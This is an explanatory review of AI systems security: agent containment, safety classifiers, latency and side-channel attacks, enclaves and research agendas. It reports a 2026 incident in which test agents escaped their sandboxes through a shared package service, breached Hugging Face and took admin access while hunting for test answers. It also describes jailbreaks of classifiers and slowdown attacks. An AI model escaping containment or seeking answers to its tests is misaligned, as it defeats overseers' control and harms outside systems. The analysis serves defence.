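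The position paper describes three possible ways to make the labels more precise. The system could estimate how much information an output contains about each input, instead of assigning an all-or-nothing label. It could remove or alter an input and see whether the agent's choice changes. Or researchers could work out which internal calculations connect an input to an output.

Removing inputs is the easiest of the three methods to understand, but it requires extra runs of the model. An attacker could also put the same instruction in two emails, so that removing either one alone changes nothing. None of the three methods yet provides the guarantees that make information-flow control attractive.

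Designers must also decide what to label. One label for a whole web page is simple, but the page may contain both the owner's text and comments from strangers. Exceptions can make labels less restrictive. For example, designers can let an agent follow instructions in digitally signed documentation, although a signature doesn't make the instructions safe.

### The July 2026 incident

Even with good policies and labels, a capable agent might find a flaw in the software that confines it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, with some of the models' usual safeguards turned off. The agents ran in separate sandboxes that were meant to have no internet access, but they could use an internal service that supplied software packages.

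OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used this service to exchange messages and reach the internet. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed them. Many were looking for answers to their test tasks, and 93% of the tasks they discussed came from a group that no OpenAI model had solved.

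The first message had appeared on May 12, during training, and one OpenAI team noticed such activity later that month. But the people who handled a security problem with the package service in early July didn't realize how significant the messages were. They rebuilt the service, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents were exchanging messages again by July 8, and OpenAI began stopping the tests after a security alert on July 19.

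According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, the setup violated three principles. Mediation was incomplete because the sandboxes blocked direct connections, but the package service could contact the internet on the agents' behalf. Information could flow between agents in separate sandboxes because they could all write to the same storage. Access intended for fetching packages also allowed agents to do much more, contrary to least privilege.

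The paper considers the objection that a sufficiently capable agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it. It replies that these failures show that the principles have to apply across the whole boundary, including shared services and indirect routes, not that containment is inherently ineffective. The paper adds that people can read, analyse and tighten an explicit policy. Removing permissions never allows a previously blocked action, provided that the enforcement software works correctly and stays the same.

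That condition is the weak point of the reply, because a capable agent may attack the enforcement software itself. The agents in July exploited previously unknown flaws. Investigators can name a failed principle after any escape, but this doesn't show that engineers could have found the gap beforehand. The paper acknowledges that such systems are difficult to build and validate, especially when they depend on large, general-purpose services. The incident is good evidence against sandboxes with powerful shared services, but much weaker evidence about simpler ones that share nothing.

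Other evidence suggests that a standard sandbox may not be enough. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the conclusion of a test with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine (a simulated computer that isolates the programs inside it) has too many exploitable features to contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

It is also hard to isolate an agent that has to do useful work. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who warns that malicious instructions could spread between personal agents through email and shared documents, much as the OpenAI agents influenced one another through the package service. OpenAI can close an unwanted channel between test runs, but an email agent has to read email. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that better safeguards have made failures less likely, but that the possible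 damage grows as the company gives Claude more access. Some of its agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, which Anthropic would not have allowed a year earlier.

### Proving that trusted code is correct

Formal verification can rule out some flaws that an agent might exploit. It proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test checks only the inputs someone tried. Verification has traditionally taken a great deal of labor. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took about 20 person-years.

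Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make verification much cheaper. Language models make mistakes, but a small checking program rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again. People therefore need to trust only the checker and the statement being proved, not the model that wrote the proof.

That prediction isn't evidence that the cost has already fallen, but verified code for agents does exist on a small scale. The Lean proofs by Garby and colleagues apply to the program that actually runs their agent and calls the model, so every agent written in their language gets the same guarantee. The guarantee depends on developers labelling the data correctly and putting checks on every sensitive tool.

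A proof also covers only the property it states. Suppose an AI proved that test programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size, if they run one task at a time. The proof wouldn't cover larger inputs, programs that run tasks in parallel, or errors that produce a wrong answer without a crash. The seL4 project took 20 person-years to prove that a whole kernel behaves as specified. Comparing that with the time needed for such a narrow proof would exaggerate any fall in the effort required.

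Proofs about memory errors would probably not have stopped the agents in July, because most of the flaws OpenAI lists involved permissions or the way a service handled requests. To rule those out, engineers would have to state exactly which requests each service should accept and prove that it accepts no others. Making proofs easier to write helps with the proof itself, but if the engineers leave a case out of the rules, a service can be unsafe even with a valid proof.

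## Where speed and security conflict

A fixed rule about which requests a service may accept takes microseconds to apply. Many other safeguards run a second model, which delays the answer and occupies processors that could serve other users. Operators therefore have a reason to shrink or skip these checks. Attackers can also exploit this conflict by slowing a system down instead of making it give wrong answers, or by learning other users' secrets from how fast it replies.

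### Checking before, during or after an answer

A safety check that runs before the model starts delays the first word by its full running time, and it can't assess the answer, which doesn't exist yet. A check that runs during the answer reads each token as the model produces it, so it adds little visible delay, but the user keeps any text shown before the check detects a problem. A review after the answer adds no delay and can lead the operator to close an account, but it can't retract the answer.

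*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) described Anthropic's first system of this kind, which used one classifier on the request and another on the answer as it was generated. When paid outsiders attacked an early version, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on most forbidden questions in a field. The classifier had flagged the content, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly 95 words, which is enough to include a detail the attacker was missing.

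Late checks are more dangerous with agents because a service can stop an answer halfway through, but it usually can't recall an email or a payment that an agent has already sent.

### The cost of Anthropic's classifiers

The 2025 system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% for the model alone. It needed 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate on live traffic by 0.38 percentage points. On a service with a million daily requests, that would be 3,800 extra refusals a day.

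In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduce computation by first checking traffic with a probe, which uses numbers that the main model has already computed. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. If the probe's score is high, a larger classifier evaluates the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because they lead to a second check instead of a refusal. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

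| Design | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attempts | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation and an 87% fall in refusals. The 87% compares a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. In the paper's table, however, the older design's rate is only 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. Two of the intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. The final system's refusal rate comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system scores real traffic but normally doesn't act on the scores.

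The saving in computation is much larger and clearer than the gain in security. Testers found one serious vulnerability in the final system in about 198,000 attempts. That result is consistent with a true rate as high as 28 per million attempts, which would be higher than the rate measured for the oldest design.

As with any cascade, the saving shrinks when the first check escalates more cases, which attackers could cause by sending many borderline requests.

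### A delay budget for 20 tool calls

Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls. The model takes one second to choose each call, the tool takes 300 milliseconds to run, and a safety check takes 200 milliseconds.

| Arrangement | Added delay | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 s | 26 s |
| Each check finishes before the tool starts | 4 s | 30 s |
| Each check starts together with the tool | 0 s | 26 s |
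| Check first for 5 calls that change something, together for 15 that only read | 1 s | 27 s |

When the check and the tool start together, the tool can run for 200 milliseconds before the check finishes, which may be enough time to delete a file. Read-only calls are safer to run this way because the software can withhold the result from the model until the check finishes. Running only these calls during the check, and making all others wait for it, is therefore a good compromise, provided that someone has correctly identified which tools are read-only. Opening a web page, for instance, looks like reading but can leak private text through the URL.

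Running checks in parallel with tool calls doesn't remove the delay from slow checks. If a tool call takes 300 milliseconds and its check takes two seconds, the check still adds 1.7 seconds. If 1% of checks are that slow, about 18% of 20-call tasks will include at least one. The operator also has to decide whether a call should go ahead when its check times out. Allowing it lets an attacker bypass the check by overloading it, but blocking it means the same overload can stop legitimate work.

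False alarms also accumulate over a task. If each check wrongly blocked 0.38% of calls, independently of the others, about 7% of 20-call tasks would be interrupted. At 0.05%, about 1% would be. Both false-alarm rates come from chat traffic, so an operator would have to measure them again for tool calls.

Users push operators for faster responses, but they also object when answers get worse. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in 2026 to shorten waits, users noticed the drop in quality and complained. They would be much less likely to notice a missing safety check.

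### Inputs that make a model slow

In 2020, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a model use as much time and energy as possible. Some processors save work by skipping multiplications by zero. A sponge example produces fewer zeros inside the network, so the processor does more work on an input of the same size. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), the original experiments increased energy use and delay about 30-fold on language models whose internals the attackers could see. One input increased a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds.

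An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a server with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a latency attack instead increases the work each request requires, so limits on the number or size of requests may not stop it.

Reasoning models are an obvious target because the length of their reasoning varies with the prompt. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-looking prompts that lead to extremely long reasoning. Across ten models, the answers averaged 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as for ordinary questions. At 20 milliseconds per token, an answer of that length would take more than six minutes. A detector that examined both the prompt and the output missed 98.4% of the attacks, presumably because the prompts look like hard questions. Under a flat-rate subscription,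 the provider pays for nearly all the extra computation.

In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, 10% of requests were hostile and took up 64.3% of computing time, roughly halving the throughput for everyone else. The hostile share of computing time is:

`share = m·r/(m·r + 1 − m)`

Here `m` is the fraction of requests that are hostile, and `r` is the ratio of the time a hostile request takes to the time an ordinary one takes. With `m` at 0.1 and `r` at 6.5, the share would be 42%. A share of 64.3% requires an `r` of about 16, so the simulated attacks took longer, relative to ordinary requests, than expected from the difference in average token counts. A service whose ordinary users also ask hard questions would lose less.

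### Overloading a car's perception

A car's detector usually proposes several overlapping boxes for each object, and other software compares them to remove duplicates. A tracker then matches the remaining boxes with objects from earlier frames. Both steps take longer when there are more boxes, so an attacker can slow the car down by making the detector report objects that aren't there. The tracker also keeps each object on its list for a while after it disappears, because a real cyclist may only have passed behind a van. False objects can therefore pile up from one frame to the next.

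Gu, Gao and colleagues measured the effects of one such attack, SlowTrack, on a small computer built for robots and vehicles. The number of tracked objects rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3.3 to 139.9 milliseconds. A car going 30 metres per second would travel four metres in the extra time. The attack also destroyed the tracker's accuracy.

The evidence that such attacks would work on a real road is weaker. Another attack, which projected patterns into the scene, caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, but the reported 97% collision rate came from a particular simulated set-up. TrackFlood, which targets newer detectors that don't need duplicate removal, digitally altered the camera images. Changes of up to 8 of 255 brightness levels increased the total delay by at most 47% with one common tracker, and the system still met all its 33-millisecond deadlines. It missed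 every deadline with another tracker when the changes were four times as large, which would also make them easier to see.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on duplicate removal and found that the attacks didn't transfer to other versions or sizes of the same detector. They also concluded that no attack could make this step take more than 100 milliseconds on a GPU. Their results don't cover attacks on the tracker, which could still be slow even if the detector is fast.

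### Caps, quotas and isolation

Operators can limit the damage without identifying the attacker. A cap limits the work one input can cause, a quota limits what one user can consume over time, and isolation reserves machines for particular users or tasks.

A cap on the number of boxes has to come before the slow step. One widely used detector program keeps at most 300 boxes per frame by default, but it applies this limit after removing duplicates, so the limit doesn't reduce that work. Fewer boxes reach the tracker in each frame, but false objects can still accumulate there. If the tracker keeps lost objects for 30 frames, it could hold up to 9,000.

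TrackShield, a defence described by Gu, Gao and colleagues, applies its caps just before the tracker matches boxes to known objects. It bases them on the 99th percentile of the counts in normal video. Under the SlowTrack attack, the caps alone cut tracking time from 139.9 to 12.6 milliseconds, and also removing probable false objects cut it to 6.3. The whole defence took about one millisecond per frame. It didn't restore the tracker's accuracy, and nobody tested it against an attack designed to defeat it.

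Such a defence can also discard real objects. At TrackShield's most aggressive setting, the tracker's accuracy score on normal video fell from 57.2 to 14.7. In the TrackFlood tests, the cap that almost fully restored one detector's speed kept only 42% of its detections on unaltered video. On a crowded street, the missing 58% could include a pedestrian, so this cap could be more dangerous than the delay it prevents.

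Software can stop a language model's answer at a fixed number of tokens. Asking the model for a short answer is no substitute, because it may still write a long one. But the simulation by Liu and colleagues already had a cap of about 32,000 tokens, and a much lower cap would cut off legitimate answers to hard questions.

A quota should count tokens, because counting requests favours attackers who make each request use many tokens. An allowance of 200,000 tokens a day would permit about ten answers as long as those Liu and colleagues produced, but it would also stop a mathematician from working through a dozen difficult proofs. Attackers can get around individual quotas by opening more accounts. The operator can respond with a shared limit for all unverified accounts, but attackers may then use up the whole allowance and lock out genuine newcomers. Reserving machines for established customers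 protects them from this, although the machines may sit idle when those customers have little work.

### What a fast reply reveals

Reusing the cached beginning of a prompt cuts the time to first token from hundreds of milliseconds to tens, according to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026). But if all customers share the cache, a fast reply to a customer's new prompt suggests that another customer recently sent one with the same beginning. For example, someone who guessed the opening of a confidential document could find out whether anyone had submitted it.

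In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent long strings of random letters from one account, then sent strings with the same first 95% from another. If the second account's replies were faster than replies to entirely new strings, the two accounts shared a cache. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache between all customers. At least five providers made changes after the researchers contacted them.

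Confirming a guess is much easier than reading an unknown prompt. Gu, Li and colleagues couldn't extract prompts word by word, because one extra cached token made too little difference to the timing. Each test also cached the guess, which spoiled later measurements. Attacks have worked better in the laboratory. In Yan and Zhang's tests (*Mirage*, 2026), one attack identified the next hidden token 92.4% of the time on a 14-billion-parameter model. But the server handled only one request at a time, which makes timing differences unusually clear, and the attacker chose from 467 candidates.

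Giving each user a separate cache doesn't help if the provider can't tell users apart. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that contacted them directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards them under its own account, Fahey found sharing at all three providers, though at OpenAI it affected only 4.8% of requests. Some providers also state in each reply how many tokens came from the cache, so hiding the timing difference wouldn't be enough to conceal cache hits.

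### The price of hiding the cache

The simplest fix is to give each user a separate cache. Yan and Zhang found that this increased the median time to first token by 44% to 46% on the 14-billion-parameter model. On a smaller model under heavy load, the server could handle about 1.6 times as much traffic with a shared cache as with separate ones, because separate caches made it recompute text that several users had in common.

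Gu, Li and colleagues expected separate caches to keep much of the benefit, because different users rarely send long prompts that begin the same way. Both views may be right for different services. In Ant Group's agent traffic, most of the cached text was the history of earlier steps in a task, which a separate cache would keep. A service where thousands of people query the same long document would lose far more of the benefit.

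Yan and Zhang's system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and delays replies only when someone seems to be probing it. An attacker has to try many different continuations of the same sensitive text, whereas an ordinary user tries few. Mirage counts the new continuations, answers the first at normal speed, and then delays replies so that they take as long as uncached ones. The GPU still skips the cached computation and can serve other requests during the delay. After two quick probes, the text has to go unused for about 138 seconds before replies return to normal speed.

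With Mirage, the three attacks that Yan and Zhang tested succeeded at most 0.4% of the time. An ordinary first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, the same as with no defence, but the same request during an attack took 418 milliseconds because Mirage delayed the reply. An attacker could therefore trigger the delay to slow down everyone who uses that text, although only by about a quarter of a second. Mirage also has to identify which text is sensitive, because it never delays replies to prompts it treats as public.

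*CacheSolidarity* (2026) describes another compromise that stops cache sharing only for text with a suspicious pattern of reuse. Compared with separating all users, it allowed up to 70% more cache reuse and reduced delays by up to 30%.

### What streamed packets reveal

Someone watching a user's internet connection may learn the topic of a chat without using the cache or breaking the encryption. Encryption hides the words of a streamed answer, but the size of each packet still reflects the length of the text inside, and the gaps between packets show how fast the model produced it.

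McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, recorded encrypted traffic from 28 models. They asked 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, repeating each one many times, and mixed these with 11,716 questions on other subjects. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering chats by their packet sizes and timing. For 17 models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing gives about 50%.

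McDonald and Bar Or also estimated that, for 17 models, if only one conversation in 10,000 were about the target topic, an observer could find at least 20% of those conversations without any false alarms. Their data are too limited to establish this. Even if a classifier had raised no false alarms on all 11,716 other questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900. At that rate, if an observer found 20% of the target conversations, only about 7% of the conversations they flagged would be about the target topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection, but a government that could collect far more traffic could train a better classifier.

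They tested three countermeasures on GPT-4o mini, which proved unusually hard to protect.

| Countermeasure | Classifier score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text to each packet | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger packets |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text arrives in bursts |
| Insert fake packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Typically two to three times the traffic |

If each token takes 20 milliseconds, sending five at a time delays the first words by 80 milliseconds and then updates the screen every tenth of a second. Few readers would mind, but a voice assistant might need the first words sooner. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

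OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced countermeasures between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined to, and several never replied to the researchers.

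## The research agendas and what became of them

Sending tokens in groups or adding fake packets can hide a conversation from someone watching the network, but not from the company whose servers run the model. In a 2017 Berkeley paper, Stoica and colleagues asked for hardware that could hide it from the company too, as one of nine research directions. Six later agendas proposed other priorities.

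### The Berkeley agenda

The 14 authors first attributed AI's recent success to huge amounts of data, software that could spread work over thousands of ordinary computers, and the open-source programs and rented machines that let almost anyone use both. Much of this came from systems research, so they expected such research to matter even more in the next stage. They then described four trends.

| Trend | Example | Problem it creates |
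|---|---|---|
| AI in mission-critical uses | Self-driving cars, robot-assisted surgery | The system has to keep learning while its decisions stay timely, robust and secure |
| Personalized AI | An assistant that learns its user's accent | It collects sensitive information about people |
| AI across organizations | Banks that pool records to detect fraud | Competitors want to learn from data they may not see |
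| Demand growing faster than chips improve | Processing the output of all the world's genome sequencers | General-purpose processors can't keep up |

The case for systems research rests mainly on the first trend. If a self-driving car met oil on the road, other cars would have to learn from its experience almost immediately. In 2017 operators typically updated their models once a day, or hourly at best, which would be too late for the next car. But a system that learns from live data also learns from broken sensors and from attackers. It therefore has to record where its data came from, recognize unfamiliar inputs, and replay decisions that went wrong. A learning algorithm can't do this without storage, scheduling and security software designed for the purpose.

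Stoica and colleagues sorted their nine research directions into three groups. The first, on acting in changing environments, covered continual learning, robust decisions and explainable decisions. The second, on security, covered secure enclaves, defences against adversarial inputs and data, and shared learning on confidential data. The third, on architecture, covered specialised hardware, AI systems made of reusable parts, and systems divided between the cloud and devices such as phones and robots.

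Some of the requests were very ambitious. In "simulated reality", a cleaning robot that finds an unfamiliar phone would scan its shape into a simulator, touch it a few times to learn its weight and stiffness, and practise picking it up there before trying it for real. The simulator would have to compute many possible futures between one real action and the next.

Position papers also advertise their authors' work, as a blog post from the time, *Paper summary. A Berkeley view of systems challenges for AI*, pointed out about the Berkeley paper. The paper cites Clipper, a serving system that Stoica and Gonzalez had helped to build, and Firebox, a Berkeley design that links thousands of processor and memory chips by optical fibre. The authors were already working on some of what they asked for, so the later appearance of that work is weak evidence of foresight.

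The blogger also reviewed Berkeley's 2009 agenda for cloud computing and found clear success on only three items after eight years. The agenda did not include several developments that had reshaped the field, such as the dominance of machine-learning work in the cloud. The blogger thought this was normal, because nobody can closely plan exploratory research.

### Six later agendas

Stoica and Song also helped write the next agenda, *MLSys* (Ratner, Alistarh and colleagues, 2019), which described a new conference for research on machine-learning systems. In *Specifications* (2024), Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues argued that language models lacked precise descriptions of their tasks. Two American agendas followed in 2025: the workshop report *Science of Safe AI* and the National Academies' study of machine learning in cars, medical robots and other systems that can physically hurt people. Christodorescu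 and colleagues then applied the principles of computer security to AI agents. The most recent agenda, *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), laid out a ten-year plan for designing AI and hardware together.

| Agenda | Diagnosis | Remedy | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratner and colleagues, 2019 | Models do well on benchmarks, but cost, delay, privacy and other problems hold back their use | A conference with reviewers from both machine learning and systems | Measures other than accuracy |
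| Stoica and colleagues, 2024 | Engineers can't build reliable systems from parts with ambiguous tasks | State what each part should do and how to check it | Five engineering properties |
| *Science of Safe AI*, 2025 | Designers put accuracy first, and companies earn little from safety | Make safety a goal of the learning algorithm itself | Depends on the use |
| National Academies, 2025 | Machine-learning researchers and safety engineers have different methods and standards | A new discipline that draws on both | Risk below a set limit |
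| Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025 | Agents depend for their security on an unpredictable model | Fixed software checks at several layers | A guarantee based on a stated assumption |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Moving data takes more energy than computing with it | Design models, software and chips together | 1,000 times the efficiency in ten years |

The conference is the easiest remedy to check. It exists, and Chen and colleagues list it among the venues that have become important, but it is much harder to tell whether it has made deployed systems better.

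Most of the tests are too vague for anyone to fail. The National Academies come closest to a usable one for safety. They propose benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and give each one a level of harm. A model passes if its risk stays below the limit however often each scenario occurs, within a stated range. As a formula:

`max over p of Σ p(s)·h(s)·e(s) ≤ limit`

Here `p(s)` is how often scenario `s` occurs, `h(s)` is the harm an error causes in that scenario, and `e(s)` is the model's error rate. Suppose a detector makes one error in a million frames in clear weather and one in 10,000 in fog, and each error causes one unit of harm. If 1% of frames are foggy, the risk is about two units per million frames. If 20% are foggy, it is about 21. With a limit of five units per million, the detector would pass the benchmark on a test set from a sunny city but fail if the range included foggy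 months. The National Academies note that few public data sets of any kind exist for safety-critical uses.

### Improve the model, specify its task, or distrust it

The agendas disagree most about how to handle a component that will sometimes be wrong. Stoica and colleagues mention an Air Canada chatbot that gave a customer the wrong refund policy, which the airline eventually had to honour. One response is to train the model to make fewer mistakes. Another is to write the refund rules down precisely and check every answer against them. A third is to assume the model will make mistakes and give it no way to promise a refund.

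*Science of Safe AI* mostly favours the first response. The National Academies also want better models, ones that can estimate their own uncertainty, detect inputs outside their competence, withstand known disturbances, and let engineers trace errors to their causes. But they don't expect better models to be enough. They compare an accuracy of 97% on a standard image benchmark with a common safety target of one error in a billion. A 3% error rate is 30 million times that target. The 97% also appears to count an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's five best guesses. With a single guess, the same network scored about 84%.

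The National Academies want engineers to add safeguards such as radar and fault detectors. If each component failed 3% of the time, independently of the others, it would take six to bring the chance of all failing at once below one in a billion. But real failures aren't independent, since heavy rain, for example, can affect several sensors at once.

In *Specifications*, Stoica and colleagues divide a task description into two parts. A statement specification describes what the system should accomplish, and a solution specification describes how the user can check the result. "Solve *x*³ − *x* = 0" includes both, because anyone can check an answer by putting it back into the equation. The question "How long does it take to go from Venice to Paris?" lacks both, since it could mean a flight from Italy to France or a drive from California to Texas, and the user has no way to check the answer.

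Good specifications make possible the paper's five engineering properties: engineers can verify a component, debug it, combine it with others, reuse it, and let it act without supervision. A system could look for ambiguity in a specification by generating several answers and asking the user to clarify if the answers differ. This would miss cases where the model makes the same wrong assumption every time. Some tasks, such as writing a good poem, have no clear specification.

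Christodorescu and colleagues compare relying on the model for security to relying on memory protection that works only some of the time, and they doubt that anyone can build a provable defence on such a base. The 2026 position paper on agent security takes a similar view. The remedy that Christodorescu and colleagues propose is also incomplete. Cryptographic proofs rest on explicit assumptions, such as the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and the researchers say it is unclear what the equivalent would be for agents.

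Much of this disagreement arises because the groups have different kinds of failure in mind. A lower error rate prevents accidents but does much less to stop a persistent attacker, so a safety engineer and a security researcher could both be right even if they reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The approaches also depend on one another. A monitor outside the model needs a policy that specifies what the user wants. For the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot that agreed to sell a car for $1, Stoica and colleagues suggest a minimum price, which ordinary software can enforce. A car that slows down when its detector is unsure needs a detector that estimates its uncertainty accurately, which takes better training. Without accurate estimates, designers have to assume the worst case, and participants in the *Science of Safe AI* workshop worried that excessive caution could make systems less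 safe.

### Secure enclaves

Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that a prompt is readable in the server's memory while the model processes it. A secure enclave is an area of a computer that even the operating system can't read. Before sending any data, a user can ask for remote attestation, in which the chip signs a description of the software it has loaded.

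In 2017 enclaves had little memory and existed only on a few general-purpose processors. Stoica and colleagues wanted them extended to GPUs and other AI chips. They suggested splitting each AI program in the meantime and running as little of it as possible inside the enclave, because a flaw in that part could still leak the data.

Intel and Nvidia's current hardware can now extend an enclave to an entire virtual machine and the GPUs that run the model, so developers no longer have to split the program. But this puts far more code inside the enclave than the Berkeley paper recommended. In September 2026 the Canadian company Cohere announced such a service, which it says hides customers' data from both Cohere and the cloud provider. Cohere plans to publish all the serving software so that independent auditors can check it for leaks.

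Three studies measured the overhead of this protection. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025) and *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) tested Nvidia's H100. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested the newer B200.

| GPU and test | Cost of the protection |
|---|---|
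| H100, throughput (Chrapek and colleagues) | 4–8% lower |
| H100, delay with two models | 21–30% longer |
| B200, inference with well-configured software | 1–3% lower throughput |
| B200, inference with standard software | 30–40% penalty |
| B200, training on eight GPUs | 10–13% penalty |

Chrapek and colleagues found that the cost fell as batches and inputs grew, and *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same for the H200.

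Asad and Grunseid traced most of the avoidable slowdown to the way the main processor gives work to the GPU. Each instruction to start a calculation crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. When they imitated one decode pass with about 181 such instructions, protection raised its duration from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The delay per instruction would account for about 2.2 of the extra 3.7 milliseconds. When they bundled all the calculations into one instruction, protection added only about 4% to the duration. Protection slows training more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted results.

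The confidential mode also turns off detailed profiling and some timers because they could leak secrets. Engineers therefore have fewer tools for finding out why a protected model has slowed down.

Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure and measured only its speed. In 2025, *TEE.fail*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, showed that someone with physical access to a server can break that security by plugging a device between the processor and its memory and recording the encrypted traffic. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains why the attack works. Current server enclaves always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, so an attacker can see when a value repeats and work out secrets from the pattern. According to SecurityWeek, attackers can extract the keys that sign attestations and then run AI work outside the enclave.

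The weakness results partly from removing a limit on enclave memory criticized in the Berkeley paper. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), the simpler encryption lets enclaves protect terabytes of memory with little loss of speed. An older consumer version of Intel's enclave changed the encryption with every write and resisted such attacks. Fixing the problem requires new processors, and Intel (2025) says its technology is not meant to prevent physical attacks of this kind.

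*TEE Anchor* points out that the attack is much harder in a guarded data centre. That helps against outsiders, but the operator's own staff can open the servers, and an enclave is supposed to spare customers from having to trust the operator. An enclave still protects customers from a hacked operating system or another tenant, and it reduces the number of employees who could read their data. In 2017, Stoica and colleagues mentioned another approach, in which cloud companies keep servers in vaults that staff enter by fingerprint or iris scan. For now, customers with very sensitive data need both an enclave and a vault.

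### Shared learning on private data

Stoica and colleagues had heard from a bank that wanted to detect fraud jointly with its competitors, and from a health company that wanted rival hospitals to predict flu outbreaks together. In both cases, the organizations would train one model without sharing their records with one another.

Secure multi-party computation lets organizations do simple calculations on their combined data without revealing it to each other. Suppose three hospitals have 120, 80 and 50 flu patients. Each splits its number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. Each hospital then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 250, but no hospital has learned another's number. Training a neural network takes far more steps, including multiplications, which need extra messages between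 the hospitals.

The Berkeley paper therefore proposed doing most of the training locally. Federated learning, which Ratner and colleagues mention as a research direction, works this way. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights, which are then combined by a server or through a secure sum. Google has used it to improve word prediction in its phone keyboard.

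The finished model can still reveal something about the people in its training data. Differential privacy limits this by adding noise, so that no single record changes the result much:

`P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S]`

The data sets `D` and `D′` differ by one person's record, `A` is the randomized calculation, and `S` is any set of possible results. A smaller `ε` gives more privacy. With `ε` = 0.1, adding or removing one patient's record can make a result at most 10.5% more probable. A standard way to achieve this for a patient count is to add random noise, which shifts the count up or down by ten patients on average. A shift of that size hardly matters for a count of 250 flu cases, but it makes a count of four cases of a rare disease useless.

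The privacy loss also adds up. Ten such counts have a combined `ε` of 1, which allows a result to become 2.7 times as likely. Operators therefore set a privacy budget and stop answering queries when it runs out. Stoica and colleagues suggested budgets that cover only recent data, for uses such as stock trading where old data is no longer secret.

A company may refuse to contribute data to a shared model even if the data stays private, because the model would also help its competitors. The Berkeley paper proposed to measure how much worse the model gets without each participant's data, then give less accurate answers to those who contribute less. This would be hard to defend among hospitals, since patients at a small hospital would get worse predictions. The measure can also misjudge contributions. If two banks have nearly identical records, removing either one's data changes almost nothing,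 so both would get a low score even if the model depends on the records they have in common.

A secure enclave offers a simpler approach, in which everyone sends their data to one protected machine. The Berkeley paper identified two obstacles: few enclaves existed, and some organizations weren't allowed to move their data. Enclaves are no longer scarce, but better hardware doesn't remove the restrictions on moving data.

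### Specialised hardware

In 2017, Stoica and colleagues expected ordinary processors to take two decades to double in performance. They saw specialised chips as the only way to keep making computers much faster, and pointed to Google's TPU, which ran neural networks 15 to 30 times faster than the processors and GPUs of its day.

That prediction was largely right, as AI companies now depend on GPUs and TPUs. The paper was wrong in a more specific prediction, that 3D XPoint memory from Intel and Micron would offer ten times the capacity of ordinary memory at similar speed. Both companies have since abandoned the technology.

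Chen and colleagues now see moving data as the main bottleneck, as it is when a language model decodes an answer. They want to stack memory on top of processors, do some calculations inside the memory, and connect chips with light. But stacked chips are hard to cool, and circuits that calculate in memory are often imprecise. AI models also change within months, while a new chip takes years to develop.

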